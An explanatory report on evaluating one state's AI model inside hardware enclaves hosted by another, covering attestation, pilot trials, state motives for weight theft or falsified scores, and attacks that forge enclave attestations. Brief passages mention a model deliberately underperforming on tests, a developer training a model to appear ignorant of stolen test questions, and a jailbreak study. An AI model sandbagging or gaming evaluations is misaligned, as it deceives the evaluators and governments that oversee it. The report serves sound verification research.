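# Weight theft and falsified results in enclave evaluations of AI models hosted by a rival state

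## How one state can test another's AI model inside an enclave

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, and compares the score with an agreed standard. The think tank CEPA observes that governments want such scores for foreign companies' models without having to rely on the companies' own claims. For now, governments need the companies' consent to test the models. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the American developer Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

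Consent is harder to get between rival states, because a test normally requires one side to hand over something it wants to keep. If the tester sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer sees them and can train the model on the answers. If the developer instead sends the model to the tester, it gives away the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model without paying to train it. An enclave offers a way to avoid both disclosures. It is a hardware-protected environment, or trusted execution environment, meant to shield code and data from the machine's owner. The weights and the questions are both loaded into the enclave, and only the score comes out.

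Such a test involves three roles. The host state holds the hardware on which the evaluation runs. The developer state is the one whose company or agency made the model, and it wants the weights kept secret. A relying state is any state that will act on the result but did not produce it. One state may fill two of these roles. For example, if an agreement obliges the developer state to withdraw a model that fails on the host's machines, the developer state is also a relying state. If the test runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer state is also the host, so weight theft is not a risk and the foreign relying state need only worry that the result is falsified. When the host is the developer's rival, both weight theft and falsified results are risks.

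### What an enclave should guarantee

An enclave's security depends on three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the enclave can read its contents. Integrity means that nobody outside can change the code or data without detection. Freshness means that the memory is current, not an old copy that someone has put back.

Freshness is easy to overlook because a check for forgery alone will accept an old copy, which is genuine data encrypted under the right key. Suppose the enclave keeps a running count of the dangerous questions a model has answered. A host that could restore the count from ten minutes earlier could lower the final score without decrypting anything.

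Keeping the weights secret depends mainly on confidentiality, and preventing a falsified result on integrity and freshness. Secrecy also depends on integrity, because a host that can alter the code inside the enclave can make it send out the weights.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the hardware provides these guarantees. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private signing key, called the attestation key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

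An attestation is a statement of which code a chip is running, signed with the chip's attestation key so that a distant party can check it. As the software loads, each layer takes a hash of the next before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the resulting list of hashes, and the distant party compares it with the list it expects.

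Trask and colleagues write that all this holds as long as the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer do not collude. A company renting cloud servers can usually accept that condition, but it is much more of a problem for states. If the United States hosts the test on Intel and NVIDIA chips, the host state has legal power over the manufacturers. If China hosts it on the same chips, collusion is less likely, but China has physical possession of the machines, which is enough to defeat current enclaves.

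### The sequence of an evaluation

The two sides first agree on the program that will run in the enclave, which consists of the software that loads the model, the test code and the form of the output. Each side reads the source code and must be able to confirm that the finished program comes from it, because a side that built the program alone could add a routine that leaks the other's secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a reproducible build, in which both sides compile the same source and should get identical files. The program contains no secrets, so both sides can inspect all of it. The tester may still want to hide its questions from the developer, and hidden questions could in principle be designed to draw out information about the weights. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out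 that a one-word output, pass or fail, can reveal very little of that information.

The developer then encrypts the weights and sends the file to the host. The file is unreadable without its key, so the host can keep it in ordinary storage. The tester can send its questions the same way.

Next, the host starts the enclave and the developer checks the attestation. The enclave generates a new public and private key, and the chip signs a report containing the measurements of the software, the public key and a nonce, which is a random number the developer has just chosen. The nonce shows that the report is new. The public key ties the report to this enclave, so the host cannot present a report from an uncompromised machine and then divert the weights to a different one. On AI hardware, the developer usually has to check two chips, because the weights pass through an ordinary processor on their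 way to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In the usual design, each chip has its own enclave, and the weights are encrypted while they travel between them.

In the key release step, the developer sends the enclave the key that decrypts the weights. The developer's key service first verifies the signature, the nonce and the measurements. If everything matches, it encrypts the key with the enclave's new public key, so that only that enclave can decrypt it, and sends it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key service runs in the same cloud as the test, someone who takes over the account can rewrite the access rules and decrypt the weights directly. A developer state would therefore want the service on its own territory, and would have to write and secure the attestation checks itself. It could also keep the service offline until the hour of the test.

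Until key release the developer can walk away having lost nothing. Afterwards, readable weights exist inside a machine that the host state controls.

The enclave now decrypts the weights and runs the tests. The host supplies the power and the network connection and can switch the machine off at any time, so the enclave can't prevent the host from interrupting a test.

When the tests finish, the hardware signs the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the enclave publishes a final attestation to a public log, binding the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the question set. A state relying on the result can then check which model and test the score belongs to without seeing the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes comparing the model's hash with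 that of the model in use. This comparison addresses cheating by the developer rather than the host, since it would catch a developer that submits a tamer model for testing than the one it deploys.

Finally the enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which leaves anything still in memory unreadable.

| Step | What it does for the weights | What it does for the result |
|---|---|---|
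| Agreed code | Excludes routines that would copy the weights out | Fixes what the score measures |
| Encrypted delivery | Gives the host a file it cannot read | Keeps the questions from the developer |
| Attestation check | Shows the developer that the enclave is genuine | Shows relying states that the agreed code is running |
| Key release | Limits decryption to the attested enclave | Nothing directly |
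| Test run | Needs confidential memory | Needs memory with integrity and freshness |
| Signed result | Nothing directly | Ties the score to one model and one test |
| Erasure | Leaves no readable copy behind | Nothing directly |

Protection against both weight theft and falsified results depends on the attestation key. A host that extracted this key could pose as a genuine enclave and receive the decryption key for the weights, or sign a score that no test had produced.

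### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working version of most of this sequence. They used AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud enclave product, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. Because memory was limited, they chose a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compressed its weights to four bits each. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

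The enclave made little difference to the scores. On the general-knowledge test the model got 51.4 percent right inside the enclave and 52.6 percent on the same number of processor cores outside it. The uncompressed model on a GPU got 58.9 percent. The paper attributes this gap to the compression and to a different limit on the length of text the model could take in. A treaty with a numerical threshold would have to specify which version of a model it means. The prototype's protocol addresses this by having an enclave compress the full model and attest that the smaller version came from it.

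The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on the GPU. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a plain processor and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the plain processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from running without a GPU. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, because it needed a larger machine than the test would otherwise have used.

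The paper's assumptions about physical attack matter more for a test between states. Its threat model includes attackers who take snapshots of memory, roll a virtual machine back to an earlier state or read secrets from side channels (indirect signals such as timing). Schnabl and colleagues say that isolation and full memory encryption deny such attackers access to data in use. Their design still requires everyone to trust the hardware vendor, and in their prototype the vendor, AWS, also ran the machines. They suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' enclaves so that each party can choose which attestation to believe, but concede that a single broken enclave would leak the weights.

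Current memory encryption gives weak protection against a hostile host. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards enclaves with very low overhead, even if that makes them less resistant to physical attack. Cloud operators then have to guard the hardware themselves, which is why confidential computing services are in effect joint products of a chip vendor and a cloud company. When the operator is the adversary, only the chip's own protections remain.

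### Pilots with real institutions

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 trial of the procedure by the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first GPU with enclave features. Each side provided a mock version of its asset, and a researcher wrote the test code against the mocks. GPT-2 and the dataset rows went into the enclave only after both sides had approved the code.

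The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would not accept for an unreleased model. The pilot provides little evidence about security because there was nothing to steal. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

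*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), a Google DeepMind post published on August 27, 2026, announced a test with real secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, an American auditing institute, tested it on unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested it on private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave combined an Intel processor with an H100 in Google's cloud.

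This pilot comes closer than the 2024 pilot to one state testing another's model, because Singapore's institute was one of the testers. However, Google was both developer and host, so the weights never left its premises and the pilot did not test how well they were protected. It tested whether an outsider could keep its questions secret and trust the result, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps there. Google could not rewrite all of its proprietary code for inspection, and AVERI accepted the set-up knowing this. Outsiders cannot independently reproduce the builds of the operating system. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. A partner on good terms with Google may find that acceptable, but a rival state relying on the result would have to trust the host to report honestly on itself.

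Model size has become less of an obstacle. In 2024 NVIDIA's enclaves worked on one GPU at a time, which ruled out large models. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has since run GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves across eight H200 GPUs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that ordinary use of the model slowed by 6.7 percent, and use with tools that record its internal activity slowed by 33 percent. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote the paper for Tinfoil, the enclave company whose platform hosted the work. The GPU computes at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but data passing between it and the main processor must be encrypted, and the recording tools require far more of these transfers. Models whose weights take up several terabytes are still impractical to run in enclaves, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*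 (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers.

### Verdicts on use between states

Scher and Thiergart consider what it would take for the United States and China to check each other's evaluations. They call the technical methods "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations" but doubt that existing hardware would withstand attacks by a state. NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks and, more important in their view, AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. They estimate that it would take one to four years to develop an enclave-based proof that the same model was trained, tested and deployed. If current chips turn out to have unfixable flaws, even the simple guarantees could take multiple years. In the meantime, they suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, repeating part of the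 evaluation elsewhere, or sending human inspectors. They add that a secure enclave does not correct a poor test, so it would still certify a misleading score if a model deliberately underperformed.

Baker and colleagues are harsher, describing the hardware security problems of verification built into AI chips as "severe, unsolved". Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave and related technologies. Chip makers tend to put speed before security. One side may also distrust the factory that made the chips, as well as the building where they run. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, chip-based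 verification will have irreparable flaws, though they allow that existing mechanisms might be secure enough.

Their subject is the oversight of thousands of chips over many months, and some of the criticism does not apply to a single evaluation. The Pour Demain test needed eight GPUs. Two states could afford to build, inspect or replace that many, so the $120 billion objection mostly does not apply. But using fewer machines does not reduce distrust of the manufacturer or the premises.

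Later research has not changed the overall judgement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates methods for verifying treaties, still classes enclaves on AI chips as needing research and development before they are fit for governance. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report says attestations from trusted hardware in an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole data centre and the outside world instead of relying on processors that both sides trust.

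Enclaves can also be measured against a published standard from the research institute RAND, which sets out what it would take to protect weights from the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's conditions for enclaves: protection against physical attack, keys that the enclave itself generates and stores, and audited, signed code. The pilots made progress on the code condition, but all of them ran on NVIDIA enclaves, which do not meet the condition on physical attack.

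## What the host state stands to gain

The doubts about current enclaves matter most if the host state tries hard to break in. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects the technology to be good enough for commercial models and other work of low or medium sensitivity, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. How hard a state tries will depend on what it expects to gain.

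A designer can start by writing down which state hosts the test, whose model it is and what the result triggers. The host and the model's origin indicate which attacks would be worthwhile. The consequences of the result and the value of the weights indicate how strong the motive is.

### Five hosting arrangements

The table assumes that failing the test costs the developer something, and that the state that wants the result writes the test questions.

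| Arrangement | Would the host steal the weights? | Which false result would it want? | Would it steal the test questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival hosts a closed model | Yes, to get a model it could not otherwise have | False fail, to hold back a competitor | No, they are its own |
| The developer's own state hosts | No, the weights are already in the country | False pass, so that its company can deploy the model | Yes, to help its next model pass |
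| A third state hosts | Possibly, for its own use or for an ally | Either, depending on its interests and on who is pressing it | Possibly, for an ally |
| The weights are public | No, it can download them | False fail if a rival hosts, false pass if the developer's state hosts | Only if another state wrote them |
| Each side hosts the other's model | Yes, in both directions | False fails in both directions, or false passes that the two sides trade | No, if each side uses its own |

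A rival host would rarely want a false pass, because it would mislead itself about a foreign model that might be dangerous. But it could gain by falsely announcing a fail and keeping the true score for its own planners.

When the developer's own state hosts the evaluation, the company usually has the weights and the government does not. The company may want to keep the weights from the government, but a government with legal power over the company does not need to attack the enclave to get a copy.

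A third state has interests of its own, even though it looks neutral. If it has no leading model, it may gain more from theft than a rival that is only a few months behind. It may also need the developer state's goodwill to keep receiving models, which would give it a reason not to fail them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until the United States had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister said the institute would keep its access before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). That dispute was between allies and concerned access, and nobody alleged a false result.

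If each side hosts the other's model, both can steal weights and report false fails, but each can also retaliate in kind, which may deter both sides. When other countries also act on the results, the two hosts could instead agree to pass each other's models. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to something much more modest than hosting each other's models. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported plans for a channel to handle AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November.

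### Moving the hardware

If the United States and China agreed to test an American company's closed model on machines in Beijing, China could copy the weights or falsely report that the model had failed. Either would harm the United States.

If the same machines were moved from Beijing to Virginia, the weights would stay in the United States, and the American government would have no reason to fail its own company's model. But China would have to act on a score from machines that its rival controls, and the United States would gain from a false pass. The move would also expose the Chinese test questions instead of the American weights.

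Moving the hardware from Beijing to Virginia therefore transfers the risk from the developer state to the relying state. Each government will prefer to host the hardware on its own territory, and each can give a sound security reason. The enclave's main purpose is to keep the weights secret if it is in Beijing and to prevent falsified results if it is in Virginia.

An alternative to choosing a host is a site that neither side controls alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a "mutually verified data center" that would run computations without exposing either side's secrets. Unlike with rented space in a third country, both sides would oversee the site and neither would have the machines to itself. The researchers think a few years of serious effort could make rules on AI development in data centres verifiable, with such a site as one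 component. Until one exists, an evaluation's designer has to choose a host and accept the threats that come with it.

### What the weights are worth

Stealing weights benefits a host only if it could not get a comparable model sooner or more cheaply another way. Theft would save it the cost of training such a model, but public figures for that cost are unreliable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has quoted $5.6 million for its V3 model. The US advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek took from American models. A thief would also avoid paying for the research and failed experiments that came before the final training run.

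The time that stolen weights would save the host state may matter more than the money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a narrower gap for offensive cyber tasks, with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, four to seven months behind closed ones in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

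The same evaluation shows how quickly stolen weights can lose their value. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, did about as well on three new cyber ranges (simulated networks that the model tries to break into) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. A Chinese host that had stolen Mythos 5 when it was released would have had that level of skill about four months sooner.

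Four months could still be worth a great deal to a state that wanted to use the model for attacks. The host could also remove the model's safeguards, or build its next model from the weights, which would extend the benefit beyond the stolen model's useful life. An unreleased model is worth even more, because the thief gets it before anyone outside the company can use it.

The American lead in AI makes weight theft a greater threat to American developers than to Chinese ones. An American host would gain little capability from copying a closed Chinese model that was eight months behind, although US intelligence agencies might want to examine it. A Chinese developer whose model was tested in the United States would have more reason to fear a falsified failing result than theft.

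A host that can run the evaluation already has enough hardware to run one copy of the model, so it could use stolen weights even if it is short of chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the size of GLM-5.5, a delayed model from the Chinese company Z.AI, as roughly 3 trillion parameters. That is about four times the size of the model Pour Demain ran in enclaves on eight H200s, so 32 H200s should hold it if its weights are stored in the same format. Chip controls limit how many copies a state can run, and so how many users or automated agents it can serve.

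US restrictions on computing power make training harder, which increases the value of a model that someone else has trained. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

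The developer state can lose more from a theft than the host gains. Scher and Thiergart note that if chip controls and very strong security for weights preserved the United States' lead, it could regulate the most advanced models through domestic law and might not need an international agreement. One successful theft during an evaluation could remove the option of relying on domestic law alone.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

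A state that wants a rival's capabilities can often get some of them without access to the weights. In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models.

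The American agencies allege that this happens on an industrial scale. In their September 2026 advisory, they accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development and reduces its cost.

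China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation allegations groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chen and Li add that the advisory offered no evidence.

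The Reuters documents fill part of that gap, since Chinese researchers themselves describe training on American models' answers. It is less clear how much this training contributed to Chinese models' progress. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the American lead. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

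Distillation of American models is good evidence that Chinese developers want what those models can do, but much weaker evidence that China would break into an enclave to get it. Distillation may break a company's terms of use but is not illegal in itself, whereas an attack on a treaty facility would breach an agreement between governments.

Distillation also gives the host less than theft would. It can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and training the new model still takes advanced computing power. It also requires querying the original model, so it doesn't help with a model that hasn't been released.

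Distillation is becoming harder even for released models. The agencies advise American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. One person familiar with Z.AI told reporters that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. If this continues, better protection of American companies' public services could make stealing weights from an enclave more attractive to a host, so a designer should not assume that last year's estimate of the motive still holds.

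### What a false result is worth

The value of a false result depends on what governments do with it. If the result only informs them, a false one affects reputations and perhaps sales. If a model needs a pass before deployment, a false pass lets the developer profit from or otherwise use a model it should have withheld, while a false fail delays deployment. A developer with an eight-month lead would lose more than a third of it to a false fail that took three months to overturn. If a fail triggers sanctions, the damage can spread to the developer's other products, and the host gets a reason for trade restrictions it may have wanted anyway.

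In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) advocates a policy of testing, standards and restrictions for advanced Chinese models, and argues that neither banning them nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. If American agencies ran tests that led to restrictions, the same government would judge the Chinese models and benefit from keeping them out.

A pass mark also makes small manipulations worthwhile. Suppose an agreement bars any model that scores above 50 on a test of cyberattack skill. To get a model barred, the host needs to add only three points if the true score is 48, but 21 if it is 30. The host gets the full benefit in either case. Without a pass mark, adding three points would hardly change anyone's view of the model.

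The governments that draft an agreement can reduce this value directly. They could decide, for example, that a first fail leads to a second test on other machines, so that a false fail would cause only a few weeks' delay. They have less control over the value of the weights. Testing after release would make theft less rewarding, but it would be too late to stop a dangerous model from being deployed.

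### A dispute over honesty alone

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models, the American government had no secret weights to steal, because DeepSeek publishes its weights for anyone to download. The evaluations could still be disputed because the government had an interest in the result.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

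In *the demonization of deepseek*, the AI developer Hartford accepts that CAISI showed DeepSeek's models to be easier to jailbreak and slightly worse on some benchmarks, but objects to the interpretation. Hartford attributes the jailbreaking result to lower spending on safety training, complains that CAISI did not test older American models for comparison, and says there was no evidence of malicious behaviour. CAISI could have measured everything correctly and still given a slanted picture through its choice of comparisons. An enclave cannot prevent that, so the two sides would have to agree on the comparisons before the test.

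The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 was more careful on this point. CAISI committed itself to a set of benchmarks in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's own published scores to rule out errors in its set-up. It then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty:

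p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and σ is a function that turns the difference between them into a probability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times DeepSeek's odds.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with one released eight months earlier. The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the disagreement:

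| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek trained its model on material close to the well-known tests, or reported the tests on which it did well. Another is that CAISI's tests happen to favour American models. Outsiders can download V4's public weights and repeat the mathematics test, but they can't repeat PortBench because CAISI has not published it.

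Some evidence counts against a simple bias. CAISI found V4 cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and explained how it chose the American model. Britain's institute published its finding that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5. But neither result triggered a penalty, so they are weak evidence of how honest a government would be about a result that did.

### Stealing the test questions

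CAISI had good reason to keep PortBench private. Harack says that a developer who knows the questions can "teach to the test", producing a model that passes without having the property the test is meant to measure. Some questions are also dangerous, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain that knowledge. Harack, Trager and colleagues list secret test content among their best practices, along with infrastructure that everyone can inspect. NIST, the American standards agency, has since built a testing platform around the same idea, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

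A host that breaks into an enclave could copy these questions even if it has no use for the weights. This is mainly a danger when the host is the developer's own state, as in the Virginia example. The host could accept a true result on the first test. Its company could then train the next version to give the right answers, or to appear ignorant if the test is for dangerous knowledge. When that version was evaluated, the enclave would run the agreed code on the declared model and sign a genuine score, but the pass would be misleading.

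Stolen questions help the host in later evaluations only if the relying state reuses them. The relying state can instead write new ones for each evaluation, or keep a large pool and retire each question after use. It would need to vary the kind of task as well as the wording, since a developer can train on close variants of a stolen question. This takes scarce expert time and makes scores harder to compare from year to year. New questions also cannot recover dangerous knowledge that the old ones have already revealed.

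## Breaking the enclave's proof of what it is running

A host state that wants to copy the weights or falsify the result can start by producing a false attestation, one that names the approved software when the machine is running something else. Since autumn 2025, academic researchers have produced such attestations on current Intel and AMD servers with cheap equipment, in some cases without attaching anything to the memory.

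Most server enclaves now protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel also has an older design, SGX, that protects single programs. The host controls the BIOS, which starts the server, and the hypervisor, the software that starts and manages the virtual machines. Both companies designed their enclaves to withstand malicious versions of this software, but not someone who opens the server and attaches a device to its memory.

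### Why the owner has an advantage

The encryption that protects an enclave's memory is deterministic: the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext (encrypted data) until the key changes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this a major root cause of the recent physical attacks. In symbols:

C = E_K(a, m)

Here m is the data, a is its physical address, K is the memory key and C is the ciphertext. If K and a stay the same, the same data gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic can't decrypt a value directly but can tell when it repeats. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one address, the observer sees only two ciphertexts. Once they know which is which, they can read every later answer without the key.

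Intel's enclaves for personal computers avoided this by changing an extra input to the encryption at every write. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel dropped this protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. The old limit would have ruled out AI evaluations, since even the small, compressed model in the Cambridge prototype has about four gigabytes of weights.

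The move to servers also removed the guarantee of freshness. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) notes that the processor therefore accepts old data as current.

AMD has closed part of this gap. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that encryption alone doesn't stop a hypervisor from restoring old ciphertext, swapping one page of memory for another, or making two addresses point to the same page. SEV-SNP blocks these attacks with the Reverse Map Table, which records each page's owner and what that owner may do with it. But the table only restricts software, so it can't stop a device on the wires between processor and memory from changing what the memory stores. Researchers have now changed memory this way, and have also shown that a host can corrupt the table itself, which makes it useless.

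### TEE.fail and the stolen attestation key

The physical attacks use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory that observes or alters the traffic. Keysight (2025) reports that two attacks researchers published in autumn 2025, WireTap (about $1,000) and Battering RAM (under $50), worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory.

TEE.fail, which followed in October 2025, works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this kind of attack cost around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. A major power could easily afford either, but the lower price also puts the attack within reach of a third-state host with a small budget and no chip industry.

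By observing a single signing operation, the researchers extracted the key that certifies an Intel machine's attestations. The values that the processor reads from memory while signing depend on the secret key, and the researchers could recognise them because the encryption is deterministic. With the key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer, even one without an enclave.

The machines the team attacked had all of Intel's updates. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the team forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements and that it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A real attacker would insert the measurements the developer expects, so the forgery would pass the developer's checks.

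TEE.fail also defeated the check on the GPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran applications, including a front end for a language model, outside any enclave while passing Nvidia's check. According to SecurityWeek, Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. A developer that checks both chips before releasing the key is therefore less protected than it seems. A false report from the processor can undermine both checks, because the GPU attestation may be genuine but describe a GPU in another building.

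The result on AMD was narrower. Sakurai notes that Intel's designs hold the attestation key in main memory, where an interposer can reach it. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues instead extracted signing keys that belonged to a program inside the enclave. They did this with AMD's "ciphertext hiding" feature turned on. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading memory even in encrypted form, but it doesn't stop an interposer, which reads the traffic directly from the wires.

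Chuang and colleagues also tried the attack on real applications. One was BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain system, which uses TDX both to keep secrets and to show users that its operators follow the rules. On a test instance, they showed that a malicious operator with one stolen key could break both guarantees, extracting the secrets and trading ahead of users without being detected. An AI evaluation relies on its enclave for the same two guarantees.

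According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), TEE.fail requires a small device at one memory slot and control of the operating system's kernel. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes to about 15, so a brief lapse in guarding the server could be enough. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that there was no evidence anyone had used the attack outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, since a state that had used it would keep quiet.

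### DDRop and the approved machine that is not

TEE.fail's equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. In September 2026, a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which uses a compact interposer board that runs at full DDR5 speed. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one brief visit to install the board and can do everything else remotely.

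DDRop drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier attacks could only read data from such a system.

In one demonstration on TDX, researchers read the memory of a victim's virtual machine by switching it into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor copy its contents unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working. They then restored the original settings, and the virtual machine kept running with its attestation unchanged. In an evaluation, a host could do this after the developer had verified that the enclave was genuine and released the key.

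In the other demonstration, the researchers passed off a rogue virtual machine as an approved one. They started a machine that could run any software they liked and replaced its record of the software it had loaded at startup with the record from a legitimate machine. Intel's firmware then issued a valid report that the machine was running the approved software. The researchers did not have to steal a key, because the attacked system itself produced the false report.

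TDX has an optional stronger mode, called cryptographic integrity, that prevents the debug-mode attack but not the forged report. This mode is worth requiring because it would protect a genuine enclave from DDRop's method of reading its memory. However, the host could still present a rogue enclave at the start, and the developer would then send the weights' decryption key straight to the host's own software. DDRop also affects AMD's enclaves, although the researchers demonstrated the forged report only on Intel's.

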